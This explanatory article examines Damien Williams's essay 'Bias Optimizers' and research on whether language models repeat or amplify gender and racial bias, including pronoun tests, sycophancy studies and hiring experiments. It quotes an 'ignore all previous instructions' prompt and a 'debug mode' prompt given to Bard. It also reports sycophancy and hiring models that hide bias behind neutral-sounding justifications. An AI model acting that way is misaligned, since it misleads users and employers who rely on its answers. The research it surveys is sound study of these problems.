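# Damien P. Williams's 2023 essay "Bias Optimizers" and its argument about AI and prejudice

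## The essay, its argument and its reception

"Bias Optimizers" is an essay by the philosopher Damien P. Williams about prejudice in chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. It appeared in *American Scientist*'s July–August 2023 special issue (volume 111, number 4, page 204). Williams argues that chatbots absorb human prejudice from their training text and from the choices of the companies that build them, and then amplify it. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than a year before the essay appeared, and Google had followed within months with a competitor, Bard, later renamed Gemini.

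Williams studies how human values get into technology. A slide in his *Audio, Slides, and Transcript for my 2024 SEAC Keynote* lists him as an assistant professor of philosophy and of data science at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. His Bluesky profile, Williams (2025), also lists a PhD in science, technology and society, the study of how societies shape science and technology and are shaped by them. He earned the degree at Virginia Tech in 2022 with a dissertation whose title includes "Belief, Values, Bias, and Agency". Williams (2024), in *Publications*, lists the dissertation next to the essay. *Bias Optimizers* belongs to the same line of work but is written for general readers. It reports no measurements of its own, and the preprint on Williams's website has no reference list.

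The preprint differs slightly from the paywalled magazine text. In the preprint's subtitle, AI "readily amplifies human prejudice", while in the magazine's more cautious one, AI tools "appear to magnify some of humanity's worst qualities". The magazine's second paragraph is harsher, though. In the preprint, Williams describes what he would think if he took chatbots' responses "at face value". He calls those responses "sexist, racist, and misleading ableist pronouncements" in the printed wording, which he quoted on his blog.

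American Scientist also printed a box of summary points that the preprint lacks. According to one point, chatbots of this kind cannot seek out facts on their own that would challenge what they have already absorbed, or reinterpret their material. This is now partly out of date because chatbots routinely search the web, although a search does not by itself change the associations a model has learned.

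### Where the essay came from

Williams had developed much of the argument before ChatGPT was released. In Byford and Williams's *Algorithmic discrimination with Damien Williams* (2021), a podcast interview from his time as a doctoral student, he traced machine discrimination to the building process, in which designers and programmers concentrate on the intended application and build in unexamined assumptions. One of his examples was the airport body scanner. An officer presses a button for the gender a passenger appears to have, and the scanner flags anything on the body that differs from a preset norm. Transgender passengers get extra searches, as do people with ostomy bags, which collect waste after some bowel and bladder operations. Nothing in the procedure prompts the officer to ask whether the norm was wrong. Williams called this a feedback loop, and his 2023 argument is closely related.

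The immediate prompt for "Bias Optimizers" came in April 2023, when Elon Musk told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that he would build a rival to ChatGPT called "TruthGPT" and complained that ChatGPT "is being trained to be politically correct" (Fortune, 2023). Williams responded on his blog that no technology is or ever has been neutral, and that builders who know their data are prejudiced but do nothing to "bracket and counterweight" the prejudice seem to want it there. He illustrated the post with a screenshot of a conversation with Bard. When the essay appeared that summer, he described it as an expansion of an earlier post, "The 'P' Stands for Pre-Trained", and several social media threads.

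In the screenshot, Williams tells Bard to ignore all previous instructions, then asks it to analyze the sentence "The doctor yelled at the nurse because he was late" and say who was late. Bard names the doctor, adds that the nurse was not late, and supports its answer by breaking the sentence into subject, verb and object, which doesn't settle whom "he" refers to. Williams then tries "The doctor apologized to the nurse because she was late". This time Bard names the nurse, rules out the doctor, and mostly restates the sentence as its reason.

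Doctors and nurses can be men or women, and grammar doesn't settle who the pronoun refers to in either case, so the correct answer both times is that the sentence is ambiguous. Bard's answers also go against common sense, because people tend to yell at whoever is late, and whoever is late tends to apologize. It helps to compare the answers with what simple rules for reading the pronoun would predict.

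| Rule for deciding who was late | "yelled … he" | "apologized … she" |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the subject of the sentence | doctor | doctor |
| Pick the noun nearest the pronoun | nurse | nurse |
| Pick the likelier latecomer, given the verb | nurse | doctor |
| Match "he" with doctor and "she" with nurse | doctor | nurse |
| **Bard's answers** | **doctor** | **nurse** |

Of these rules, only the gender stereotype fits both answers, which is a lot to learn from two prompts. But Williams changed the verb as well as the pronoun, so some odd rule about verbs could produce the same answers. He also asked both questions in one session, where an earlier answer can influence a later one, and he got only one answer to each, although the program picks its words partly at random. A proper test would change only the pronoun, use a new session each time, and repeat each question enough times to estimate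 how often each answer occurs.

In an undated Mastodon thread, Williams tested Bard with sentences about a doctor, a nurse and money owed, varying the pronoun. With "she", all three of Bard's drafts misread the grammar in a way that avoided making the doctor a woman. With "he" in the same structure, Bard had almost no trouble, though one draft said the nurse was owed the money. With "they", Bard sometimes correctly replied that the sentence is unclear, and at other times picked the nurse and "corrected" the pronoun to "she". Because the pronoun varies, the thread is better evidence than the screenshot, but it covers only a handful of runs.

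In the same thread, Williams told Bard to pretend that it was running in debug mode and to list the weights that tie occupations to genders. Bard produced a table that listed doctor as 65% male, nurse as 85% female and secretary as 90% female. Williams rightly called it "probably factually inaccurate". A chatbot cannot look up its own weights, so such a table is only more predicted text. He also warned that "none of this is dispositive", because he had no access to the real training data.

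Later tests of ChatGPT and Gemini showed a similar lean. Ms. Magazine's *ChatGPT Thinks Doctors Are Male* (2024) describes putting the yelling sentence to ChatGPT more than a year later. ChatGPT named the doctor and, when pressed, attributed this to "common gender associations in English sentences". That explanation, like Bard's debug table, deserves little weight. The magazine got a similar result from Gemini.

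Williams left both the Bard test and his caveat out of the essay. The preprint instead opens with the lesson that "women can never be doctors or presidents", which presents a strong tendency as an absolute rule. None of these prompts could show that Bard had amplified a prejudice, because that would require comparing its answers with the training text.

### Models, recipes and pumpkin pie

A language model is a program trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. During training, the model is given the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that actually follows would have received a slightly higher probability. After billions or trillions of tokens, the weights reflect, among many other things, which words tend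 to appear together. Companies then usually add preference training, which rewards the model for answers that human or automated raters prefer.

Williams approaches chatbots through two older programs from the 2010s, Word2Vec and GloVe. These produce word embeddings, which are lists of numbers assigned to words so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. Williams (2026), in *On Bullshit Engines' Politics*, a book chapter that restates much of the essay, gives the standard example of how this goes wrong, in which the numbers for "woman" are close to those for "secretary" and "nurse" and far from those for "president" and "doctor". The GPT in ChatGPT stands for "generative pretrained transformer". A transformer is a newer design that weighs the words of a passage against one another, so it can treat the same word differently depending on the words around it. Williams's technical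 history is wrong in places, but his main point is that the newer systems kept the prejudices of the older ones.

To demystify algorithms, Williams compares them to recipes in *Bias Optimizers*. An algorithm is a set of instructions, and his favorite is the recipe for pumpkin pie. A cook who wants more cinnamon, cardamom and nutmeg has to adjust the whole recipe, because changing only the share of dry ingredients produces, in the preprint's words, "a crumbly, spongy mess". The comparison prepares readers for his later claim that builders cannot fix prejudice by adjusting one output at the end.

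The recipe comparison is misleading on one point, because a cook can read a recipe, but nobody can simply look through a model's billions of weights and find the link between "nurse" and "she". Engineers write the training procedure, and that procedure sets the weights, so readers should not take the preprint's phrase "the bias programmed into these systems" to mean that a programmer typed the bias in.

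### The argument in six steps

Williams does not number his steps. Put in order, the preprint's argument is this.

1. **"Bias" has two senses.** It can mean prejudice. It can also mean the "fundamental values and expectations" that steer any system toward a goal, and in that broad sense every technology has bias. The harm comes from prejudicial bias, which is systematically worse treatment or portrayal of a social group.

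2. **Values enter through data, design and use.** Books, social media posts, police reports and patient records carry the views of the people who wrote them, often without a single slur. Designers then decide which patterns count for more and whom to include in testing. A company that tests a camera's blink detection on no one of Asian descent has built in an assumption about its customers. Deployment can stack one bias on another. Williams imagines a hospital that links an AI able to infer ethnicity from x-rays to a second one that misdiagnoses kidney disease in Black patients, adds a chatbot to explain the results, and passes everything on to the doctors as advice.

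3. **Training reinforces associations.** A model learns by strengthening links between words that occur together, and a prejudiced link gets the same treatment as any other. Williams expects the problem to grow as the systems become more powerful.

4. **Fluent output passes for objective output.** The answer arrives in smooth prose from a computer, and people call it "objective" or "just math". A stereotype gains an authority that it never had in somebody's old email.

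5. **The system is therefore a "confirmation bias optimizer".** Confirmation bias is the psychologists' name for the habit of favoring information that fits what one already believes. Williams applies it to a machine that reinforces learned associations and returns the answer a user is most likely to accept.

6. **So data, ownership and regulation must change.** Some bias in the broad sense will always remain, which makes the choice of values the real question. Williams wants training data that people have agreed to give, rules that force companies to be honest about their products, and marginalized people in charge of design. He also proposes "bias bracketing", a design in which a system keeps checking its own associations and looks for alternatives.

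Much of Williams's argument depends on distinguishing two senses of "bias", built-in values and prejudice. The claim that every system has values built into it is close to true by definition, but it does not show that any given system is prejudiced. The evidence for that has to come from steps 2 and 3. Engineers use the word in a third sense. *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (2026) describes a body of work in which bias is an adjustable number inside a neural network, tuned for better performance. Williams comes close to that vocabulary when he calls bias "a set of parameters", but he is talking about values. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, reviews philosophers' attempts to find a single category behind all these uses, and warns that the concept may be too mixed for systematic study.

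The argument depends most on step 3, which has the least support. Bias amplification means that a skew is stronger in a model's output than in its training data. If "nurse" goes with "she" in 80 percent of cases in the training text, a model that writes "she" 80 percent of the time has repeated the skew, and one that writes it 95 percent of the time has amplified it. Reinforcing an association during training could lead to either. Williams uses "replicate", "iterate", "exacerbate" and "amplify" interchangeably, and the preprint has no figures for distinguishing repetition from amplification.

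Step 5 combines two mechanisms that are better kept separate. A model that has only learned to predict text gives a likely continuation of the prompt, so it echoes a user's assumptions only to the extent that the prompt's wording makes this likely. The tendency to please the user comes from preference training, in which raters reward the answers they like. Preference training is absent from the preprint. Williams describes it in the 2026 chapter as large groups of people telling the system whether it got an answer right and nudging it closer, which makes the claim about acceptance easier to defend than it was in 2023.

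### Lying and bullshit

Near the end of the preprint, Williams proposes that regulators make companies label their chatbots "bullshit engines". The phrase goes back to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose book *On Bullshit* (2005) Williams had already asked Bard about in his Mastodon thread. Williams does not explain it in the preprint, but he sets out the reasoning in the 2026 chapter. Someone who tells the truth reports what he believes to be the facts, and if he is mistaken, he has made an error but has not lied. A liar also needs a belief about the facts, because he has to steer his listener away from them. A bullshitter does not need one, because he wants to tell a good story and does not care whether it is true.

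Williams places chatbots in this last group. He argues that the same process produces true and false answers, so a "hallucination", the industry's word for a confident fabrication, is not a malfunction. When he writes that GPTs "do not care" about error or harm, the literal claim is that nothing in next-token prediction measures truth. This holds for basic training, but it is less clear once raters score the model's answers, because careful raters can reward accuracy and so push the model somewhat toward getting things right.

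The bullshit account, which treats a chatbot as indifferent to truth, can explain why it states a stereotype as confidently as a fact, but not why its errors tend to make doctors male and nurses female. Williams needs the claim about data and design in step 2 to explain that pattern. A reader could accept either the bullshit account or the bias account without the other.

### Reception

The essay is rarely mentioned in print outside Williams's own work, and no published rebuttal or citation by another scholar is known.

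Williams develops the essay further in his 2026 chapter for a volume on the political theorist Langdon Winner. The chapter follows the essay's history of AI closely, in places almost word for word, from the quarrels of the 1960s through Word2Vec to the transformer. It adds Winner's 1980 argument that people build their politics into the things they make, knowingly or not, which Williams uses to support the broad sense of "bias" that the essay had only asserted. Its footnotes cite sources, including a 2017 paper in *Science* by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan on human-like biases in word embeddings, for claims that had none in the preprint. Williams also draws a sharper conclusion, that AI matches human values all too well and that many of those values are terrible.

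The chapter cites *Bias Optimizers* for a side point, that programs for detecting AI-written text are biased against non-native English speakers and neurodivergent students. The same footnote lists a study by Liang and colleagues and a Bloomberg report. The essay gives detectors only a few lines, and in the preprint those lines concern neurodivergent and disabled writers, so the claim about non-native speakers has to rest on the other two sources. Williams returns to the essay's central idea on his blog, where he calls in *Failures of “AI” Promise* for teaching students and professionals how "bias confirmation and optimization work".

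## Whether language models amplify bias or only repeat it

Williams writes that AI has "an unusually great capacity" to amplify human bias. He leaves out the step in which a program turns a language model's probabilities into words, which partly determines whether the model's output is more skewed than its training text.

### A worked example

Suppose 70 percent of the training sentences about nurses use "she" and 30 percent use "he", and a model has learned these proportions exactly. It gives "she" a probability of 0.7. If the program running the model picks a word at random in proportion to the probabilities, about 70 percent of its sentences will use "she", but if it always picks the most likely word, all of its sentences will use "she".

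Engineers can choose something in between with a setting called temperature. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 1, nothing changes. At 0.5, the program squares each probability before rescaling, so odds of 7 to 3 become 49 to 9, and "she" appears in about 84 percent of sentences. If a company trains a new model on those sentences and samples from it at the same temperature, the odds become 2,401 to 81, or about 97 percent.

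| How the program picks the word | Sentences with "she" |
|---|---|
| In proportion (temperature 1) | 70% |
| Temperature 2 | 60% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 84% |
| Temperature 0.5, after retraining on that output | 97% |
| Always the likeliest word | 100% |

These figures are hypothetical. Real models learn proportions imperfectly, and real prompts contain other clues. But the example shows that the same model can soften, repeat or amplify a skew, depending on one setting.

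### Repetition in embeddings, amplification in photographs

The best-known early evidence comes from word embeddings. Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to time how quickly people pair concepts, such as names with pleasant or unpleasant words. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) measured the closeness of word embeddings instead of reaction times in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, using GloVe trained on web text. The embeddings placed European American names nearer to pleasant words and African American names nearer to unpleasant ones. They also placed male names nearer to career words and female names nearer to family words.

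In *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a Princeton CITP blog post about the work, Narayanan adds that the embeddings alone could predict the percentage of American workers who were women in 50 occupations. One would expect this from a system that repeats the patterns in its text, but it doesn't rule out amplification, because a model that exaggerated every gap could still rank the occupations correctly.

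Zhao, Wang and colleagues measured amplification directly in *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), though in programs that label photographs. Women were the cooks in 67 percent of the cooking pictures in the training set. On new pictures, the trained program labeled 84 percent of the cooks as women. Averaged over all activities, the gender skew grew by 5 percentage points, and slightly under half of the activities showed amplification.

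A language model can amplify bias by always choosing the most likely output. Taori and Hashimoto illustrate this in *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) with pictures of women who could each be a doctor or a nurse, in a dataset with twice as many nurses as doctors. A program built to be right as often as possible labels all of them nurses. A program that picks each label at random, in proportion to its probability, labels about two-thirds of them nurses, which preserves the ratio but produces more mistakes. A company that only wants accurate labels can therefore strengthen a stereotype without intending to, which supports Williams's view that design choices carry values.

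### Retraining on a model's own output

The second route is through training text, which companies collect from a web that increasingly contains the output of earlier models. Taori and Hashimoto simulated this with the same kind of photographs, using activities whose pictures showed women about 70 percent of the time. The first model chose the label "female" 90 percent of the time. They then added new pictures in rounds, using the current model to label 80 percent of them, and retrained it each time. After 16 rounds, the model chose "female" 97 percent of the time. For activities that skewed male, its labels also became more male.

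Fresh human data can limit the process. Suppose each round adds *m* examples labeled by people and *k* labeled by the model, and a newly trained model's bias differs from that of its training data by at most δ. Under Taori and Hashimoto's assumptions, total amplification then stays below δ(*m* + *k*)/*m*. With four machine labels for every human one, the limit is five times the initial error. This limit is reassuring if the error is one point, but useless in the photograph task, where the error was already about 20 points. The worked example has no such limit because it retrains only on model output.

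They also ran the loop with GPT-2, an early language model, on sentences that often led to toxic text. Toxic passages made up 23 percent of the dataset but only 14.5 percent of the first model's output. After 13 rounds, the figure was still 14.5 percent when the model sampled its words, but had dropped to 11.5 percent when it searched for the most likely continuation. Most of the text was not toxic, so favoring likely text probably reduced toxicity. If this holds more widely, models will tend to reduce open abuse, which is uncommon in most text, and amplify mild stereotypes that most writers share.

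In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) ran a more recent test on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with half a billion weights. They first trained it on about 28,000 human-written professional biographies. Then, five times, they had it write new biographies and trained it on those. They mainly measured how unevenly the model recognized men and women in the same profession.

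In one setup, each new biography began with the opening words of a human-written one, and the gap score rose from 13.2 to 19.4. In the other, the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, and the gap score peaked at 18.8 in the second round and ended at 13.5, almost where it began. By then the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had dropped from 42 to 25 percent, about what guessing would give. The gap may therefore have narrowed more because the model was failing than because it had become fairer.

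Proskurina and colleagues describe the rise in bias as consistent and argue that it comes before other signs of damage. The first round supports them, since the gap widened in both setups while MMLU scores barely changed. The later rounds are less clear, because the first setup ended slightly below its starting score on CrowS-Pairs, a test of whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences. A half-billion-weight model trained on one kind of text is also very different from a commercial chatbot.

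### Preference training and agreeable answers

Williams runs next-token prediction and preference training together, but the two can pull in different directions.

In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) examined each training stage separately using OLMo 3, whose developer publishes the training data and a copy of the model after each stage. They had four successive versions of the model write a total of 9,600 stories about workers in 15 occupations, without specifying the worker's gender. A second model then classified each character as male, female or neither.

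The odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after training on example answers as in the version that had only learned to predict text. They reached 2.77 times that baseline after preference training and 3.14 times after a last stage that rewards answers a computer can check, so most of the increase came before preference training. In an occupation that began at an even split, the full increase would mean about 76 percent women.

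The result fits neither repetition nor amplification very well. The stories overrepresented women relative to the American workforce in all but the most male-dominated occupations. Yet in the example answers used for training, most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men, and female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7 percent. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that this surplus is too small to explain the shift. Despite the shift, the stories still reflected stereotypes about which jobs are more female. When the researchers did state the gender, later training made the stories about men clearly more varied in content. The stories about women showed a smaller gain in variety after the first stage and no significant gain after the other two.

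Preference training can also narrow a model's answers. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes attempts to make models match a target mix of genders over many answers. For one occupation, a model chose women 8 percent of the time without extra training and 0 percent after direct preference optimization, a common method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The paper attributes this to the method pushing a model toward a single best response, which has an effect similar to always picking the most likely word.

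The third route to amplification is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. It is also the route closest to Williams's phrase "confirmation bias optimizer". *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred in Anthropic's preference data. Raters sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. The paper also describes tests in which 11 models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48 percent of cases.

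*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes the mechanism mathematically. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a form of preference training that optimizes a model to score highly with a second model that imitates human raters. If the raters lean toward agreement, this training can strengthen that lean. The amplification is relative to the model before preference training, not to the training text. Agreement is also different from prejudice, since a sycophantic model would echo a user's egalitarian views as readily as a bigot's.

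A chatbot can confirm a user's beliefs without flattery. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. People tended to choose search terms that favored what they already believed, although few reported looking for confirmation. In one study, 774 participants each read a ChatGPT answer to a one-sided query, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". The answers mentioned the opposing view, yet on three of the four topics, participants who read answers to opposite queries ended up with beliefs about half a standard deviation apart.

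This is good evidence for part of Williams's idea, but here the slant comes from users, and a system built for relevance returns it to them. Another of the studies suggests the effect is easy to weaken. Leung and Urminsky gave 793 people a chatbot prompted for either the most relevant answer or a balanced one. The balanced version led to different beliefs about aging and mental ability, and users rated it just as useful and relevant. However, each participant read only one answer, so the experiments cannot show whether beliefs become more fixed over months of conversation, or whether prejudice builds up as people and models learn from each other.

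### Amplified compared with what?

Many reports of amplification compare a model with the labor market instead of its training data. Smith (2025), in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, argues that AI tools amplify stereotypes and gives the example of image generators that showed women in 16 percent of pictures of financial analysts, although women hold 43.9 percent of those jobs in the United States. The pictures misrepresent the profession, but if women also appeared in 16 percent of the training photographs of financial analysts, the generators only repeated what they had learned.

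Comparisons with the labor market also give mixed results. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that one image generator, Gen-4, exaggerated gender imbalances by about 44 percent relative to American labor data, while two others, Nova Canvas and Titan G1 V2, reduced them. Such systems therefore don't inevitably amplify bias.

For language models, Gadhia and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kotek and colleagues that resembles a larger, more careful version of Williams's Bard test. The study used ambiguous pronouns across many occupations and found stronger stereotypes than American labor figures would justify. The most relevant result Gadhia and colleagues cite is from Thaler and colleagues (2026), who traced links between gender and occupation from Dolma, a large collection of training text, into the output of an earlier OLMo model. The skew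 was stronger in the output than in the text, and later training reduced it but did not remove the stereotypes.

Testing Williams's claim requires this comparison, and the result supports him for one model and one kind of bias. It does not show that the same is true of every prejudice he mentions. Researchers can rarely make the comparison for commercial chatbots, because their makers do not publish the training text.

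### Two predictions

Williams predicts that the problems "will only increase" as systems become more powerful. The evidence on sycophancy is mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites a comparison of 17 models in which larger size and training for step-by-step reasoning made models more resistant to sycophancy, while training meant to align them with human preferences made them more sycophantic, so greater ability and greater agreeableness have partly separate causes.

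*Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports that telling Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta, to reason step by step lowered its bias scores but did not change the direction of its occupational stereotypes. Bias with the instructions was almost perfectly correlated with bias without them, at 0.97 or above.

A model can also stop producing openly prejudiced statements and still respond differently to different people. Smith and her colleagues sent ChatGPT text in ten varieties of English. Compared with replies to standard American and British English, replies to the other varieties contained 19 percent more stereotyping and 25 percent more demeaning content. Such a difference can appear even when nobody mentions race or nationality, so a test that asks a model about a group could miss it. Gadhia and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Hofmann and colleagues (2024), that suggest later training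 changes how bias shows without removing the associations behind it.

Better models do not automatically become unprejudiced, but the evidence does not establish Williams's prediction that bias must grow with ability. A direct test would use the same questions to detect open and covert bias in models of increasing ability, while keeping their training text and later training as similar as possible.

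The other prediction, from the magazine's summary of Williams's essay, is that chatbots cannot seek out contrary information on their own. This was already too strong in July 2023, because Microsoft had added a web-searching chatbot to Bing that February. Current models also write their own search queries and work through long tasks as agents, so they can find evidence against a stereotype and revise an answer accordingly.

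A more defensible claim is that chatbots can look for contrary evidence but may not do so unless their training or instructions call for it. A model that turns a user's slanted question into a slanted search query will have the same problem as the people in Leung and Urminsky's experiments.

### The essay's technical history

Some of the essay's technical mistakes don't affect its argument about prejudice. Williams places a split among AI researchers at Dartmouth in the 1960s, but the Dartmouth AI workshop took place in 1956. He also calls ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, one of the first language models. But he defines a language model as something that estimates how likely words are to go together, and he describes ELIZA as rephrasing the user's statements as questions.

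Williams's confusion of tokens with embeddings matters a little more, because it affects his later suggestion that builders alter "associative tokens" to reduce prejudice. He writes that systems turn language into "mathematical representations known as 'tokens'", but this describes embeddings. Changing the tokens would change how a program divides up text, while the associations are in the embeddings and the model's other weights.

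Williams makes a larger error when he says that Word2Vec and GloVe made fewer associations as their training text grew, a problem he says the transformer solved. In the first Word2Vec paper, *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) report nearly the opposite. When they represented each word with 300 numbers, accuracy on a test of word relationships rose from 23.2 percent after training on 24 million words to 45.9 percent after 783 million.

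GloVe learns from counts of which words appear near each other. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, estimate that the number of different word pairs grows roughly as the 0.8 power of the amount of text, so ten times as much text gives about six times as many pairs. Two facts may explain Williams's claim. More text did not always help, since GloVe did better on questions about meaning when trained on Wikipedia than on a larger news collection. These programs also looked only at short stretches of text, typically ten words on either side in GloVe's case. But that limit had nothing to do with the size of the collection, and correcting Williams's claim does not affect his point about inherited prejudice.

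Williams's most consequential mistake concerns the Enron emails, which became public during the investigation of the collapsed energy company. He attributes the prejudice in Word2Vec and GloVe to the training text that was readily available, and his only example is this collection, which contains slurs and sexual jokes. His figures for its size match those of Klimt and Yang (2004), who count 619,446 messages from 158 users in *Introducing the Enron Corpus*. But Mikolov and colleagues trained Word2Vec on about 6 billion tokens of Google News, and Pennington and colleagues trained GloVe on Wikipedia, news archives and a large crawl of the web. Stanford NLP's list of the published GloVe versions also includes Twitter as a training source, but not Enron.

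Williams is wrong about the Enron emails' role in Word2Vec and GloVe, but the emails did play a part in the history of AI. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Immortal Life of the Enron E-mails*, researchers used them to build systems that sort and summarize email, among other things. *The Pile* (2021), a large public collection of text for training language models, later included them. In *Outlier and collapse*, Zimmer (2026) traces a historical link from the emails to today's models.

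Correcting this mistake strengthens Williams's case. Caliskan and colleagues found the prejudice in embeddings trained on ordinary writing from the web. If it had come from one company's emails, engineers could have removed it by choosing better text.

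## How well the essay's examples hold up

Williams draws his cases from hiring, medicine, policing, disability benefits and the detection of AI-written text. Only some involve language models, and readers can conclude little about a chatbot from evidence about a face-matching program.

| Case in the essay | Kind of technology | Source named in the preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé sorters reject women and some minorities | Word embeddings, by Williams's account | None |
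| A chain of hospital AIs misadvises doctors about Black patients | Image model, diagnostic model and chatbot | None (imagined) |
| Police systems misidentify Black people | Facial recognition and crime forecasting | None |
| Benefits systems use outdated ideas about care | Scoring formulas | None |
| Detectors flag neurodivergent writers | Text classifiers | Rua Williams, Janelle Shane and Turnitin |

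### Race and gender in hiring

Williams writes that prejudiced training text led automated résumé sorters to reject women and "certain minorities" more often than white men. The closest well-known case is a tool that Amazon built and then scrapped. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had trained it on ten years of applications, mostly from men, and that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's". This supports the claim about women, but the prejudice came from Amazon's own records, not Enron's emails.

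Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested the kind of system Williams describes. They took 554 résumés, added names typical of Black or white men or women, and used three modern embedding models to compare them with 571 job descriptions. For each job, they shortlisted the 10 percent of résumés whose embeddings were closest to the description's.

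The shortlists favored white names in 85.1 percent of tests and Black names in 8.6 percent. They favored men in 51.9 percent and women in 11.1 percent. Black men did worst, losing to white men in all 27 comparisons.

The result depends heavily on which names the researchers chose. To mirror the American population, they picked white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large text collection as the Black men's names. When they used equally common names instead, the shortlists favored Black names in 51.9 percent of tests and white names in 22.2 percent. The models may therefore have responded partly to how common a name was, which would still put applicants with rare names at a disadvantage.

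Chatbots asked to make the decision themselves now often lean the other way. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of invented applicants, identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white one. The models decided whether to offer each applicant a phone interview. GPT-3.5, from 2023, accepted only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. An earlier field experiment with human recruiters at 108 large companies found a gap of 1.6 points.

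None of the 13 newer models significantly favored white names. Nine favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points, though two of those results were weak. GPT-3.5 also preferred men, while 10 of the 12 newer models tested for gender preferred women. Williams's description seems to fit the chatbots of his time, but one 2023 model is limited evidence about a generation of them. Gao and colleagues suspect that later training reversed the gap. That fits the OLMo results, in which later training made female characters more common, but Gao's team compared only finished models.

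More realistic tests can produce larger gaps. In Karvonen and Marks (2025), *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, models that looked fair in a simple test became biased once the prompt included a company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percent, always in favor of Black and female candidates, even though every prompt told the model not to discriminate. The models justified their decisions in neutral-sounding terms, so an employer who read their reasoning would not have noticed the bias. Some models also inferred race from a college affiliation, so deleting names is not enough to prevent bias.

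The preference for women is fairly consistent across studies. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites work by Rozado, who found it in nearly all of the 22 models tested, across 70 professions. Findings on race are less consistent. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment by An and colleagues with about 361,000 fictitious résumés, in which leading models favored women but disadvantaged Black men.

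The bias a model shows also depends on what it is asked. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were up to three times as likely to hire a woman as an otherwise identical man, yet recommended lower pay for her, in some cases around 89 cents on the dollar. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), models played job seekers who read and scored advertisements. When the wording was subtly exclusionary, the Black personas gave the lowest scores, about 6.8 out of 10.

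An average can hide gaps of this kind. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) reports on an experiment with 35,280 generated résumés in 98 occupations. The average gender gap in screening scores was close to zero, but women scored lower in some male-dominated occupations and higher in some female-dominated ones. This pattern resembles the stereotype Williams has in mind.

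### A hiring tool in real use

All of these experiments used invented applications or simulated decisions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) used records of 4 million real applications to 156 employers, all scored by one vendor's algorithms. It looked for adverse impact, which in American employment law means a substantially lower selection rate for one group. A common rule of thumb is a rate less than four-fifths of that for the most-selected group. Of the applications from Black job seekers, 25.87 percent went to positions with adverse impact against Black applicants. The corresponding figure for Asian applicants was 14.74 percent.

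*AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026) identifies the platform as pymetrics. About 29,000 more applications from Asian job seekers would have advanced if the platform had selected them at the same rate as the most-selected group for each position. Earlier audits had missed the disparities because they pooled results across positions. Suppose 60 percent of Black applicants and 40 percent of white applicants advance for one job, and the rates are reversed for a second job with the same number of applicants from each group. The pooled rate is 50 percent for both groups, even though each job has a 20-point gap.

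This is the strongest evidence that automated hiring has disadvantaged real people on a large scale, but it concerns a vendor's assessments, not a chatbot or a résumé sorter built on word embeddings. Unequal selection rates also don't show whether equally suitable applicants received different scores.

Leaving the final hiring decision to a person, as employers often say they do, may not do much to counter a biased program. In a University of Washington experiment, 528 people chose among job candidates. They showed little racial bias when they worked alone, but when a simulated AI gave them biased recommendations, their choices mirrored its bias.

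### Disability in hiring

The evidence on disability is closer to what Williams would expect. In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 compare a graduate student's résumé with a stronger version that added an award, a scholarship, a panel appearance and a membership, all related to disability. GPT-4 ranked the stronger version first in only 15 of 60 trials.

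| Disability mentioned | Stronger résumé ranked first, of 10 trials | Same test, GPT-4 with instructions against ableism |
|---|---|---|
| Disability, unspecified | 5 | 10 |
| Blindness | 5 | 8 |
| Depression | 2 | 2 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 | 5 |
| Deafness | 1 | 9 |
| Autism | 0 | 3 |

In one explanation, GPT-4 listed less emphasis on leadership as a weakness of the autism version, although that version's extra award was for leadership. Extra awards unrelated to disability brought no penalty. But the researchers tested only one résumé and one job, and GPT-4's judgments were inconsistent. When they gave it two identical résumés, it rated them equal only 7 times out of 10.

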